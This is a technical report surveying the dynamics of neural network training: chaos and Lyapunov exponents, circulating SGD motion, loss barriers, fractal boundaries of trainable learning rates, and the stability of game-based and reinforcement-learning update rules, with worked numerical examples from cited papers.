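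Deterministic maps can thus have spread-out long-run distributions without minibatch noise. In *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, Kong and Tao (2020) demonstrated a similar route from periodic to irregular motion on the function x⁴/4 − ε cos(x/ε) with ε = 0.001, a broad bowl covered with fine ripples. The weight followed a period-two orbit at step size η = 2.5ε and began to move irregularly at about η = 3.5ε. The irregular motion at first stayed inside a single ripple, and only larger steps could carry the weight out.

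### What the theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a class of networks, the average change in the loss per step goes to zero. Over n steps, the changes add up to the final loss minus the initial loss, so their average is that difference divided by n. If the loss stays bounded, this average must go to zero as n grows, whether or not the gradient does.

They devote most of their analysis to showing that the loss stays bounded. Their main theorem covers fully connected networks trained by SGD with cross-entropy and weight decay, and it requires no bound on the curvature or the noise. If the layers start small enough and the learning rate is at most the reciprocal of the decay coefficient, weight decay keeps the weights in a bounded region. With probability 1 − δ, the average expected change in the loss per update over n steps is then at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n, so taking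 a hundred times as many steps shrinks the bound tenfold. They concede that practical networks may not start in the required region, and they prove a second version for networks with batch normalization.

The theorem gives no information about how low the loss ends, since it holds both for a network that never does better than guessing and for one that fits its data perfectly. It does not even guarantee that the average loss converges. A quantity can drift up and down ever more slowly, so that each step changes it less and less while its average never settles. Zhang and colleagues cite Jean-Christophe Yoccoz's construction of a continuous map on a bounded region whose time averages have no limit. They prove that for continuous maps of this kind, the distribution of visited states still approaches an invariant measure along some sequence of times. Their paper leaves open whether time averages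 can also fail to converge when a neural network is trained by gradient descent.

Invariance also suggests why a lower learning rate need not reduce the gradient. Let g be a batch gradient and H the Hessian. To second order, one update changes the average loss by −ηE‖∇L‖² + ½η²E[gᵀHg]. Under an invariant measure the change is zero, so

E‖∇L‖² ≈ (η/2)E[gᵀHg]

Making η ten times smaller does not reduce the right-hand side if training moves to regions ten times as sharp. With full batches, g equals ∇L, and the relation implies that the average curvature along the gradient is 2/η, the familiar stability threshold. Zhang and colleagues present their version as heuristic because it treats the curvature as constant along each step.

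Lowering the learning rate provably helps at first. If the weights follow an invariant measure that is not confined to stationary points, one update at any sufficiently small learning rate lowers the expected loss. This matches the drop that practitioners see when they cut the rate after a plateau. The proof covers only that one update, though, and the distribution that training later reaches at the smaller rate could have a different average loss.

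### Circulating motion under SGD

The distribution of weights can be stable while the weights circulate steadily, just as water can circulate in a basin while its level stays constant. Minibatch noise can produce this even in a quadratic valley. Let the loss be (x² + 3y²)/2, and let the noise in each slope have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two slopes. For small η, the noise and the steps back toward the minimum balance at long-run variances of η/2 for x and η/6 for y, with a covariance of 0.2η. The two weights therefore have a correlation of about 0.69, although no term in the loss links them. The distribution is stretched along a diagonal, so points with equal loss are not equally likely.

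The noise usually pushes x and y in the same direction. After a push up and to the right, the weights drop first and then drift back to the left, because y returns to zero three times as fast as x. After a push down and to the left, they rise first and then drift back to the right. Both paths run clockwise around the origin. On average, x Δy − y Δx is −0.4η² per step, where Δ is the change over one step and a negative value means clockwise rotation. This average would be zero if the noise in x and y were uncorrelated. Reversing the order of the steps would reverse the rotation but leave the distribution of positions unchanged.

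Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, developed this idea for deep networks. In a continuous-time approximation of SGD, they write the long-run density as proportional to e^(−Φ/T), where T is a noise level that depends on the learning rate and batch size. The function Φ plays the role that one might expect the loss to play, and the two are related by

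∇L = (D + Q)∇Φ − T div(D + Q)

Here D describes how the gradient noise is spread over directions, Q is an antisymmetric matrix, and div takes derivatives of the matrix entries with respect to the weights. The term Q∇Φ is always perpendicular to ∇Φ, so it moves the weights along surfaces where Φ is constant. If the noise is uncorrelated, equally strong in all directions and the same throughout weight space, Q is zero and Φ is the loss up to a constant factor.

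Real minibatch noise is uneven across directions in weight space. Chaudhari and Soatto found gradient-noise matrices with a rank as low as 1% of the number of weights, so the noise acts in only a small fraction of directions. They conclude that SGD's most likely weights are generally not stationary points of the loss, and that its most likely paths are closed loops rather than random jitter around such points. The "limit cycles" in their title come from this uneven noise and persist in the limit of small steps, whereas period-two orbits come from steps that are too long for the curvature and need no noise.

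In *Rethinking the limiting dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) kept training networks long after their performance had stopped changing. The weights kept moving, and the distance they traveled grew as a power of the number of updates. Kunin and colleagues solved the motion exactly for linear regression trained with momentum. In their solution, a modified loss determines the distribution of weights and velocities, and steady probability currents make the two oscillate together. They also found effects predicted by the theory when they trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, but the exact solution applies only to the linear problem.

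Weights that keep moving may not have a stable distribution. In a noisy quadratic valley, the stationary variance of a weight grows without limit as the curvature S approaches zero, because the pull back toward the minimum vanishes. Along a flat direction with persistent noise, the weights therefore spread out indefinitely and have no invariant distribution. The loss can still be stable, since moving along such a direction does not change it. Stable performance is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the distribution of the weights has stopped changing.

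Weight decay can confine some of this motion. When weights feed into a normalization layer, gradient steps are perpendicular to the weights and lengthen them, while weight decay shrinks them, so their length stays roughly constant. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) finds the same balance when the steps come from minibatch noise. The weights then move on a sphere, which has finite area, so their direction can keep changing and still have a stable distribution.

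## How nearby training runs separate

The multipliers at a fixed point describe small displacements from weights where training could stop. For a run that is still moving, we can ask whether another run that starts from almost the same weights will stay nearby. A trajectory is *stable* if every run that starts close enough to it stays close to it.

A trajectory can be stable even without a stable fixed point. Gradient descent with η = 1 on the loss log(1 + e^(−w)) has no fixed point, yet two runs that start close together get closer at every step. Conversely, two runs can separate early in training and then settle at two different stable minima.

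### The finite-time Lyapunov exponent

If two runs differ by a small displacement δ, each step multiplies δ by the linearized update map at the current weights. After t steps,

δ(t) ≈ (I − ηH(t−1)) ⋯ (I − ηH(1))(I − ηH(0))δ(0)

where H(t) is the Hessian at θ(t). The product looks like the one for minibatch SGD near an exact fit, but here the factors differ because the weights move. The *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* over τ steps is the average exponential rate of separation:

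Λ = (1/τ) ln(‖δ(τ)‖ / ‖δ(0)‖)

An exponent of 0.69 means that the distance doubles at each step on average, and −0.69 means that it halves.

The double well at η = 2 provides an example with a known answer. The update is u(t+1) = 3u(t) − 2u(t)³, and each step multiplies a small displacement by 3 − 6u(t)². From u = 0.5:

| Step | Weight u | Total stretching | Exponent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.250 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
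| 2 | −0.156 | 9.6 | 1.13 |
| 3 | −0.461 | 27.3 | 1.10 |
| 4 | −1.187 | 47.0 | 0.96 |
| 5 | −0.215 | 257 | 1.11 |
| 6 | −0.624 | 699 | 1.09 |

For a typical run, the exponent approaches ln 3, or about 1.10, because u can be written as √2 sin φ and each step triples the angle φ.

Two runs that start 10⁻⁸ apart are about 7 × 10⁻⁶ apart after six steps. Growth at this rate has to stop after about 18 steps, because the weights stay between −√2 and √2. Measuring well past that point would bring the exponent closer to zero, even though the motion would be just as irregular. An estimate from two real runs therefore depends on which steps it includes.

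### An 83-weight network at a small learning rate

*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* applies this idea to the small iris classifier from the start of this report. The network has four inputs, ten hidden units and three outputs. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa trained it on 120 flowers with cross-entropy loss and full batches, so the runs had no randomness after initialization. They made copies of the initial weights, added a random number between −10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸ to each copied weight, and trained the original and the copies separately. They measured the distance between two runs as the sum of the absolute differences between matching weights.

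At η = 0.01 the loss fell steadily, while the distances between nearby runs rose and fell in patterns that varied with the initial weights, and even between copies of the same network. In the long run the distances tended to increase, though not exponentially.

The copies may have separated because they were heading for different minima. If so, copies that start close enough together should head for the same minimum and stop separating. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa tried smaller and smaller perturbations, saw the same behavior each time, and concluded that no perturbation is small enough to keep the runs together. That is hard to establish by shrinking the perturbation. While the distances are tiny, each is proportional to the initial distance under the linear approximation, so a smaller perturbation gives the same curve at a smaller scale, whether or not the trajectory is stable in the long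 run.

They also considered random drift. If the loss is flat in many directions, the weights could wander along those directions without affecting it. This fits the finding that setting single weights to zero after training changed the loss very little in many cases. To test for drift, they compared each weight's final distance from its starting value with the total distance it had traveled. A weight that takes n random steps of equal length typically ends only about √n step lengths from its start. In the trained network, the two distances were proportional, and no weight combined a long path with a small displacement. This counts against random wandering, but not against flat directions.

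The researchers think the most likely explanation is that, under cross-entropy, the weights keep moving slowly outward even after the network classifies the flowers correctly. Runs that move outward in slightly different directions would then drift apart. This fits the slow growth in distance, since the weights of linear classifiers move outward only logarithmically over time. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. One way to test it would be to add a penalty on large weights, which they expect would make the trajectories more stable.

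Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa also perturbed the weights late in training, after 4,000 steps. Near an attracting fixed point, the distances between runs should shrink exponentially. Most stayed flat or shrank slowly, some dropped sharply and then leveled off, and a few grew. A connected set of minima would produce a sharp drop followed by a plateau, because displacements along the set do not shrink. They also mention nearby saddles, which could slow the runs or send them elsewhere.

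### Larger learning rates

At a learning rate of η = 1, the loss went up and down before approaching zero. In many runs the distance between slightly perturbed copies of a network grew exponentially at first, and later it often oscillated with a short period. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa estimated the growth exponent from 500 random initializations, with five perturbed copies of each. The average exponent settled at about 0.33 as they made the perturbations smaller. At that rate the distance grows by 39% per step, so a difference of 10⁻⁸ reaches 1 in about 56 steps.

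At η = 5 the loss was usually so high that the network was barely learning. The loss alternated between cycling among three narrow ranges of values and moving irregularly. This resembles *intermittency*, a known route to chaos in which irregular bursts interrupt regular motion. A few weights accounted for the bursts while the others stayed nearly constant. Exponents estimated from the loss alone were significantly positive for some initializations but not for many others.

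The estimate of 0.33 is biased toward positive values. For each initialization, the procedure chose the time window that best fit an exponential. It then discarded the result if R² was 0.9 or less or the exponent was below 0.05, which excluded all negative exponents. The discarding alone probably has little effect on the average, because about 90% of initializations passed. If the rest had exponents of zero, the average would be about 0.30. The choice of window is a bigger concern, because it selects the part of the run in which the distance's growth is closest to exponential.

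More importantly, exponential separation over a few dozen steps does not establish chaos. On a quadratic loss with curvature 2.33 and η = 1, each step multiplies every displacement by −1.33, which gives an exponent of 0.29, but the motion is not chaotic. Chaos also requires that the weights stay in a bounded region and that nearby runs keep separating there. The iris runs at η = 1 stopped separating exponentially and went on to learn the task, so their exponents describe a temporary instability. Experiments with 83 weights cannot settle whether that instability also occurs in networks of practical size.

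### The same measurement on digits and photographs

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, repeated the experiment on a network with 50,890 weights, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, again with full batches. At η = 10 the distance grew exponentially for about 30 steps, and the average exponent over 50 initializations was 0.68, so the distance nearly doubled at each step. The share of initializations with a clearly positive exponent rose from none to nearly all as η increased from about 1 to 10. Training was fastest near η = 7.5, where that share reached 100%. They found a similar pattern in a small convolutional network and in a fully connected network with 789,258 weights, trained on CIFAR-10.

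They attribute the speed to a balance between exploring weight space and descending the loss. That the two learning rates coincide does not show that separation speeds up learning, because a higher rate lengthens useful steps as well as unstable ones. With sigmoid units, training was about equally fast over a wide range of rates, which makes the coincidence less striking. The networks also started from weights with standard deviation 1, far larger than usual for a layer with 784 inputs, and the target accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 30%.

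In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa compressed each digit-network trajectory into one number per step, chosen to preserve the distances between steps as well as possible. The exponents calculated from these numbers were similar to those from the full set of weights. In one example at η = 10, the separation between two runs leveled off after 24 steps, about when their test accuracies stopped rising and falling together. The researchers also trained one network and 25 perturbed copies at each learning rate in a range. The compressed endpoints stayed close together up to about η = 7.5 and spread widely above it.

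### Loss barriers and the butterfly effect

A large distance between two trained networks does not mean that they differ in any important way, since both may lie in the same flat region. A *loss barrier* tests for this by measuring how far the loss rises on the straight line between them:

barrier = max over α of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)]

where α runs from 0 to 1. For example, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both exact minima of (uv − 1)²/2 and lie on the same curve of minima. The line between them passes through (1.25, 1.25), where the loss is 0.16, so that is their barrier. A barrier shows that no straight low-loss path connects two networks, but a curved one may still exist.

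Kwok and colleagues used barriers to study ResNet-20, a residual network, on CIFAR-10. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, perturbed the copy once, and trained both to the end with the same batches and data augmentation, using deterministic arithmetic. Without a perturbation, the two networks finished identical. The perturbations ranged from 0.01% to 10% of the size of the initial weights. Some pointed along the gradient of a random batch, and others in random directions.

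Perturbations of 0.01% at initialization reliably produced large barriers. Even changing a single weight by less than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware was enough. The same perturbations had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, or 125 of the 25,000 steps. Halfway through training, only the 10% perturbations still produced a barrier. The direction of the perturbation hardly mattered at initialization but did matter later in training.

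Two networks can also differ only because their hidden units are in a different order, which leaves the output unchanged. Kwok and colleagues therefore looked for the reordering that brought the two sets of weights closest together, but this did not lower the barriers. A better matching method might lower them, but they consider this unlikely because their method does lower barriers between networks with unrelated initial weights. Larger or earlier perturbations also led to greater differences in internal representations.

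A longer warm-up (the period when the learning rate gradually rises) and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers caused by perturbing the initial weights. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on both.

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) finds a similar pattern when the copies differ in data order. Copies of a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100 shared the same data order up to a certain epoch, and then each received its own. The later they split, the lower the average loss along the line between the finished networks.

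### Did the distance grow exponentially?

Kwok and colleagues report that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, contrary to what the linear approximation suggests. This result may be compatible with the exponents from the iris and digit networks, despite the apparent conflict. In the ResNet-20 runs, the curves of distance against time were nearly the same for every perturbation size. If the linear approximation had held throughout, a perturbation 1,000 times larger would have kept the runs 1,000 times farther apart.

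Brief exponential growth at the start could have erased the difference. At a rate of 0.33 per step, a perturbation grows 1,000-fold in about 21 steps, too few to notice on a plot of 25,000 steps. However, the networks and training methods are too different to assume that the same rate applies, and Kwok and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

Their fine-tuning runs show why distance alone is a poor measure. They took a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, perturbed it at the start of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, and measured its final distance from an unperturbed copy. That distance was 39.4 for a perturbation of 0.001% and 40.4 for one of 1%. In both cases the loss barrier between the two networks was zero to two decimal places, so their weights had moved far apart without leaving a region of low loss.

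More pretraining did not always make fine-tuning more stable. For the language model BERT, the longest-pretrained checkpoint had the largest barriers on two of five tasks. OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, also became less stable in some cases as pretraining continued. Distance and barrier were closely related in the image networks but hardly related in the fine-tuned language models.

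### Predicting the final loss

If exponents reflect which part of weight space a run has entered, they might predict how it will end. Sharafi, Martin and Hallerberg (2024), in *On the weight dynamics of learning networks*, tested this on a network with nine weights and biases. They trained it to learn y = 10x₁ − 2x₂² 8,000 times from a standard initialization, half with ReLU units and half with tanh units, and computed all nine exponents, one for each independent direction. The largest exponent was positive in 33% of the ReLU runs and 62% of the tanh runs.

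Sharafi and colleagues describe these runs as chaotic, but the exponents have a different meaning from those at large learning rates. The learning rate was 0.00003, so overshooting would require a curvature above about 67,000. They also computed the exponents from the continuous-time equations, in which displacements grow only where the loss curves downward.

Some ReLU runs failed, ending with a loss above 100, and Sharafi and colleagues tested predictors meant to identify them early. They scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

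| Epochs completed, of 23,467 | Best single exponent | All nine exponents combined | Current loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.988 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| 640 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.972 |
| 1,280 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.972 |
| 1,920 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The exponents predict failure very well, but so does the loss, which takes no extra computation to measure. Sharafi and colleagues doubt that the exponents improve the predictions enough to justify computing them. Predictions of which runs would end with a loss below 4 were less accurate.

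The best early predictors of failure were the three most negative exponents, which moved close to zero in failed runs, probably because the hidden ReLU units had stopped responding. Such a network outputs a constant, so its loss on this task is at least 108, the variance of the target. Its hidden weights have no gradient, so displacements in them neither grow nor shrink. If so, the exponents identify runs that have become stuck, which has little to do with chaos.

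### A proof of chaos

For a simple loss, chaos in gradient descent is a theorem. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, Liang and Montúfar study the loss (uv − y)²/2, where u and v can be single weights or vectors. For single weights with y = 1 and η below 1, their formula for the largest usable learning rate describes an ellipse:

u² + v² − ηuv = (4 − η²)/η

Gradient descent converges to a minimum from almost every point inside the ellipse and from almost no point outside it. At η = 0.5 the ellipse crosses the u-axis at about 2.739. Five runs that start close to that point, with v = 0, end very differently:

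| Starting u | Final u | Final v | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.70 | −1.04 | −0.96 | 2.01 |
| 2.71 | −0.74 | −1.36 | 2.39 |
| 2.72 | −0.57 | −1.75 | 3.38 |
| 2.73 | −1.24 | −0.81 | 2.19 |
| 2.74 | Diverges | Diverges | None |

Liang and Montúfar prove that every neighborhood of a boundary point, however small, contains a positive area of starting points that lead to minima in each range of sharpness between the lowest value, 2, and the stability threshold, 2/η. Measuring the start more precisely therefore does not help predict the final sharpness at the boundary, and large steps do not reliably lead to the flattest minimum.

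The reason is visible on the ellipse. Each of its points corresponds to an angle φ, with

u + v = 2√((2 + η)/η) cos φ
u − v = 2√((2 − η)/η) sin φ

Substituting these into the update shows that one step of gradient descent moves φ to π − 3φ. A run that starts on the ellipse stays on it, and the angle between two neighboring runs triples at every step. Each step stretches the ellipse and wraps it around itself three times.

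*Topological entropy* measures how fast the number of distinguishable trajectories grows with their length. Tripling produces about 3^N distinguishable trajectories of N steps, so the entropy is log 3. Liang and Montúfar prove that, for vectors of any length, gradient descent on this loss has entropy of at least log 3 whenever η|y| is below 1.

The entropy is still at least log 3 at small learning rates such as η = 0.01, where the ellipse crosses the line u = v at about 14.2, far from any ordinary starting point. The ellipse is a curve with zero area, and runs that start inside it almost always end at a minimum. Entropy counts all possible trajectories, including those that random initialization will never produce, so positive entropy does not mean that a typical training run is chaotic.

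Adding a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)(u² + v²), makes the outcome less predictable near the boundary. Only two minima remain when λ is below |y|, and a run converges to either the one nearer its starting point or the one farther away. Near some boundary points, starting points that lead to different outcomes lie arbitrarily close together. The boundary changes from a smooth ellipse into a *fractal*, a shape with detail at every scale. Liang and Montúfar prove that, after accounting for symmetry, it consists of three smaller copies of itself.

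They estimate its *box-counting dimension* at 1.249. A boundary has dimension D if the number of squares of side s needed to cover it is proportional to s^(−D). A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a set that fills an area has dimension 2. Knowing the starting point ten times more precisely shrinks the area of uncertain starts by a factor of 10 for a smooth boundary, but only by a factor of about 5.6 for a boundary of dimension 1.249. The self-similarity is proved, while the value 1.249 is a numerical estimate for one choice of settings.

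The proofs extend to matrices only for special initial weights. For ordinary networks, the evidence is experimental. Liang and Montúfar trained a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of CIFAR-10 with full batches. At moderate learning rates, the final sharpness followed 2/η closely. At higher rates, slight changes in the learning rate made it jump between nearly all values below 2/η, much as in the table.

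### The boundary of trainable settings

A small change in the learning rate can also determine whether training converges or diverges. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped this for a network with one hidden layer of 16 units and a separate learning rate for each of its two layers of weights. He trained the network from the same initial weights with each pair of learning rates on a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, usually for 500 steps, and colored each point by its outcome. He then zoomed in on the boundary between the two outcomes about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

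The boundary showed new detail over more than ten powers of ten in scale. This happened with tanh units, with ReLU units, with no nonlinearity, and with a single training example. Another experiment varied the average initial weight instead of one of the learning rates. Minibatch training also gave a fractal boundary, which surprised Sohl-Dickstein, who had expected noise to blur the fine structure.

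Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions by hand and notes that some parts of the boundary cannot be fractal. If the first layer's learning rate is tiny, only the output layer trains, which is linear regression, and its dynamics have an exact solution with a simple stability threshold. Calling the boundary fractal is also an idealization. With tanh units and a fixed number of steps, the final loss is a smooth function of the learning rates, so the detail must end at some scale, though that scale may be too small to resolve with 64-bit numbers.

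Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the experiment on a transformer with 95,973 weights, trained with Adam to predict characters in Shakespeare. One learning rate applied to the attention layers and the other to the rest of the network. The estimated dimensions ranged from 1.54 to 1.98 across regions. At a dimension of 1.98, knowing the learning rates ten times more precisely would reduce the uncertain area by only about 5%.

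The highest values need cautious interpretation, because a random scatter of successes and failures would also have a dimension near 2. Torkamandi counted a run as converged only if its late losses passed three fixed cutoffs, so tiny differences between borderline runs could produce such a scatter. The results show that outcomes near the boundary are extremely sensitive to the learning rates, but they are weaker evidence for a particular geometric structure.

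This sensitivity is a problem for methods that tune learning rates by following the gradient of the final loss. Sohl-Dickstein points out that the best settings are often close to the edge of instability, so tuning leads toward the region where that gradient is least useful.

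## Training rules that descend no single loss

Gradient descent moves the weights downhill on a single loss function, but some training methods have no such function. For example, two networks may train against each other, or a network may learn from targets it computes itself. Such a method still defines an update map with fixed points and multipliers, but it may have no loss whose value measures progress.

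### The symmetry test

Write a training rule as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηF(θ(t))

where F gives a direction at each setting of the weights. For gradient descent, F is ∇L. For any other smooth F, one can ask whether it is the gradient of some function J. The answer depends on the *Jacobian* of F, the D × D matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which Fᵢ changes as weight j increases. If F = ∇J, that entry is a second derivative of J. The order of differentiation does not matter, so the Jacobian must be symmetric.

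The converse holds if the Jacobian is symmetric over all of weight space. The integral of F along a path from a fixed starting point then depends only on the endpoint, and this function of the endpoint is J.

Gradient descent passes the test because its Jacobian is the Hessian. Weight decay adds the same number to every diagonal entry, so it passes too.

An update rule F can lower a loss at every step even if its Jacobian is not symmetric. Suppose two weights are trained on the same loss L, but the first has twice the learning rate of the second. One off-diagonal entry of the Jacobian is then twice the other, so F is not a gradient unless both entries are zero. Small steps still lower L, and rescaling the first weight makes the Jacobian symmetric.

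### Two learners with opposed goals

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces artificial images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. In the original version, whatever lowers one network's loss raises the other's by the same amount. The simplest game of this kind has one weight per player and the function f(x, y) = xy. Player x descends f while player y ascends it:

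x(t+1) = x(t) − ηy(t)
y(t+1) = y(t) + ηx(t)

Here F = (y, −x), and the off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are 1 and −1. Changing the units of x or y cannot give them the same sign. With very small steps the weights circle the fixed point at (0, 0) and come back to where they started, so no function can decrease all the way along their path.

With steps of finite length, the circle becomes an outward spiral. The multipliers are 1 ± iη, and each step multiplies x² + y² by exactly 1 + η². At η = 0.1, the weights complete a turn in about 63 steps and double their distance from the fixed point in about 139. At η = 0.01, doubling takes about 13,900 steps, but the distance still grows with every step. No learning rate stabilizes this game, whereas a small enough one stabilizes gradient descent at any minimum with positive curvature in every direction, because the multipliers of gradient descent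 are real.

The order of the updates matters too. If the update to y uses the new value of x instead of the old one, the multipliers have absolute value 1 for any η below 2. The weights then stay on an ellipse, where x² + y² − ηxy is constant.

Giving each player some curvature of its own makes the fixed point attracting, but only for short steps. If the Jacobian has an eigenvalue a + ib, the multiplier 1 − η(a + ib) has absolute value below 1 only when

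η < 2a/(a² + b²)

When the players are uncoupled (b = 0), the learning rate limit is the usual 2/a, where a is each player's curvature. For f = 0.045x² + xy − 0.045y², each player has a curvature of 0.09, and the xy term lowers the limit from about 22 to about 0.18.

### Which points attract the players

In a game with several players, F combines the gradients of each player's loss with respect to that player's weights. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) splits the Jacobian of F at each point into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A. If A is zero everywhere, the game is a *potential game*, and the players together perform gradient descent on one function, even if none of them computes it. This can happen even when the players have opposed losses. For example, if one player chooses x to minimize x² + y² and the other chooses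 y to minimize −(x² + y²), then F = (2x, −2y), which is the gradient of x² − y².

If S is zero everywhere, as in the xy game, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game *Hamiltonian* and show that continuous-time play leaves ½‖F‖² unchanged, which for xy is half the squared distance from the fixed point. To counter the rotation, they propose *symplectic gradient adjustment*, which replaces F with F + λAᵀF. In the xy game, the extra term pulls the weights straight toward the fixed point. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, the distance halves about every seven steps. In other games, the wrong sign of λ can attract the weights to an unstable fixed point. On a small GAN test problem, simultaneous gradient descent failed, while the adjusted version converged quickly. *MultiLRSGA* (2026) builds on this correction for games with many players.

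The split applies to the Jacobian but not to the game itself. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) notes that F is generally not the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game, so solving the two pure cases does not solve the mixed case.

A player in a game would like to end at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can lower its own loss by changing only its own weights. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, show that gradient-based learning can be attracted to points that are not equilibria, even locally. Their construction includes the game

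f(x, y) = x² + 2xy + y²/2

where x descends and y ascends. At (0, 0), the second player has the worst position available to it, because with x = 0 any change in y would raise f. Yet the Jacobian's eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 1.32i, so the point attracts the weights at any learning rate below 0.5. At η = 0.1, a start at (0, 1) shows how. At first y moves away from zero and reaches 1.22 after four steps. Meanwhile x has moved to −0.67, which reverses the slope that y is climbing, and y turns back. Balduzzi and colleagues avoid such cases by definition: they call a fixed point stable only if S has no negative eigenvalue near it, and every point that is stable in this sense is a local Nash equilibrium.

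Learning can also miss equilibria that exist. Suppose both players minimize the same function x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2. The point (0, 0) is an equilibrium because neither player can lower the loss alone, but it is also a saddle because they can lower it by moving in opposite directions. Mazumdar and colleagues extend the stable-manifold argument for gradient descent to show that players with small learning rates almost never converge to such saddles. Avoiding the saddle helps the players in this example, since they reach a lower loss. In many randomly drawn control problems with several players, however, the saddle was the game's global Nash equilibrium.

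In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium attracts the players' weights if each player's loss has positive curvature there in that player's own weights and the steps are short enough. This result does not cover the xy game, where each player's loss has zero curvature in that player's own weights.

Gradient dynamics in games may never settle. Mazumdar and colleagues note that the Van der Pol oscillator, which converges to a cycle, is the gradient dynamics of a two-player game, and that the chaotic Lorenz system is the gradient dynamics of a three-player game. Both systems run in continuous time, so their motion does not come from overly long steps, unlike the motion in the double well. It is closer to the circulation that uneven minibatch noise produces in SGD, but it arises without noise.

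### Learning from one's own predictions

Reinforcement learning trains a program to act so as to collect rewards. Many methods estimate the *value* v(s) of each state s, the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward k steps away counts γᵏ as much as an immediate one. *Temporal-difference learning* (TD) updates this estimate after every move from a state s to a state s′ with reward r:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α(r + γv(s′) − v(s))∇v(s)

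The target r + γv(s′) contains the estimate v(s′), so it changes when θ changes, but the update treats it as fixed.

Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, illustrate the danger with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. There is one weight. The first state has feature 1 and estimated value θ, while the second has feature 2 and estimated value 2θ. All rewards are zero, so θ = 0 is exactly right. Updating only the first state gives

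θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α(2γθ(t) − θ(t)) = (1 + α(2γ − 1))θ(t)

If γ is above 1/2, the multiplier exceeds 1 at every positive α. With α = 0.1 and γ close to 1, an estimate of 10 becomes about 11 and then about 12.1. Raising the estimate by 1 raises its discounted target by 2γ, which is more than 1, so the gap between them grows with each update.

This example passes the symmetry test, as any smooth rule with a single weight does. The update descends J(θ) = (1 − 2γ)θ²/2, which is an upside-down parabola when γ is above 1/2. But J does not measure accuracy. The squared prediction error is (2γ − 1)²θ²/2, and gradient descent on it would shrink θ. Baird proposed a method of this kind in 1995, but Sutton and colleagues report that it often learns slowly and needs two independent samples of each next state.

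With more weights, the Jacobian of F is generally not symmetric, so F is not the gradient of any loss, but TD may still converge. Suppose three states follow each other in a cycle and each has its own weight. The update to the first state's estimate depends on the second state's estimate, but the update to the second doesn't depend on the first, so the Jacobian is not symmetric. All its eigenvalues still have positive real parts, so TD converges if α is small.

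Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, describe TD as minimizing a function that changes at every iteration. They write the squared error as H(θ, w), where θ sets the targets and w is the weight being fitted. The algorithm lowers H by adjusting w, copies w into θ, and starts again with new targets. A common stabilizing technique keeps θ frozen for K gradient steps. In the two-state example this changes the multiplier to

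2γ + (1 − α)ᴷ(1 − 2γ)

which is still above 1 whenever γ exceeds 1/2 and α is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, it rises from 1.08 for K = 1 toward 1.8 for large K. Freezing the targets for longer makes each round of this example worse.

More balanced data helps. Suppose each visit to the second state ends the episode with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to that state. Updates at the second state then lower θ, because the estimate 2θ exceeds its discounted target. With γ = 0.95 and a small α, TD converges as long as the first state receives less than 39% of the updates. A program that followed the chain would make only 9% of its updates at the first state.

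More generally, TD is stable if the estimate is linear in its weights and the updates follow the states that the program visits. Stability is no longer guaranteed if the data comes from another source, such as old records or a different way of acting. Sutton and colleagues restore the guarantee by emphasizing some updates more than others. Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so neither result covers them, though Asadi and colleagues note that divergence is rare in practice.

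### Policies that generate their own data

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy's weights θ directly, using data that the policy has just produced, so each update changes the data for the next one. If the environment stays the same, the expected return J(θ) is still a fixed function on weight space, because it averages over the data that a policy with weights θ would generate. The on-policy gradient, computed correctly, is the gradient of J.

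The number that training software prints is usually something else. Programs commonly compute a *surrogate loss*, which holds the sampled actions and returns fixed and has the correct gradient only at the current weights. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and picks the first with probability p. The expected return is p. The surrogate, averaged over fresh samples, is −p ln p:

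| Probability p | Expected return | Surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.095 |

The policy improves throughout, while the printed loss first rises and then falls.

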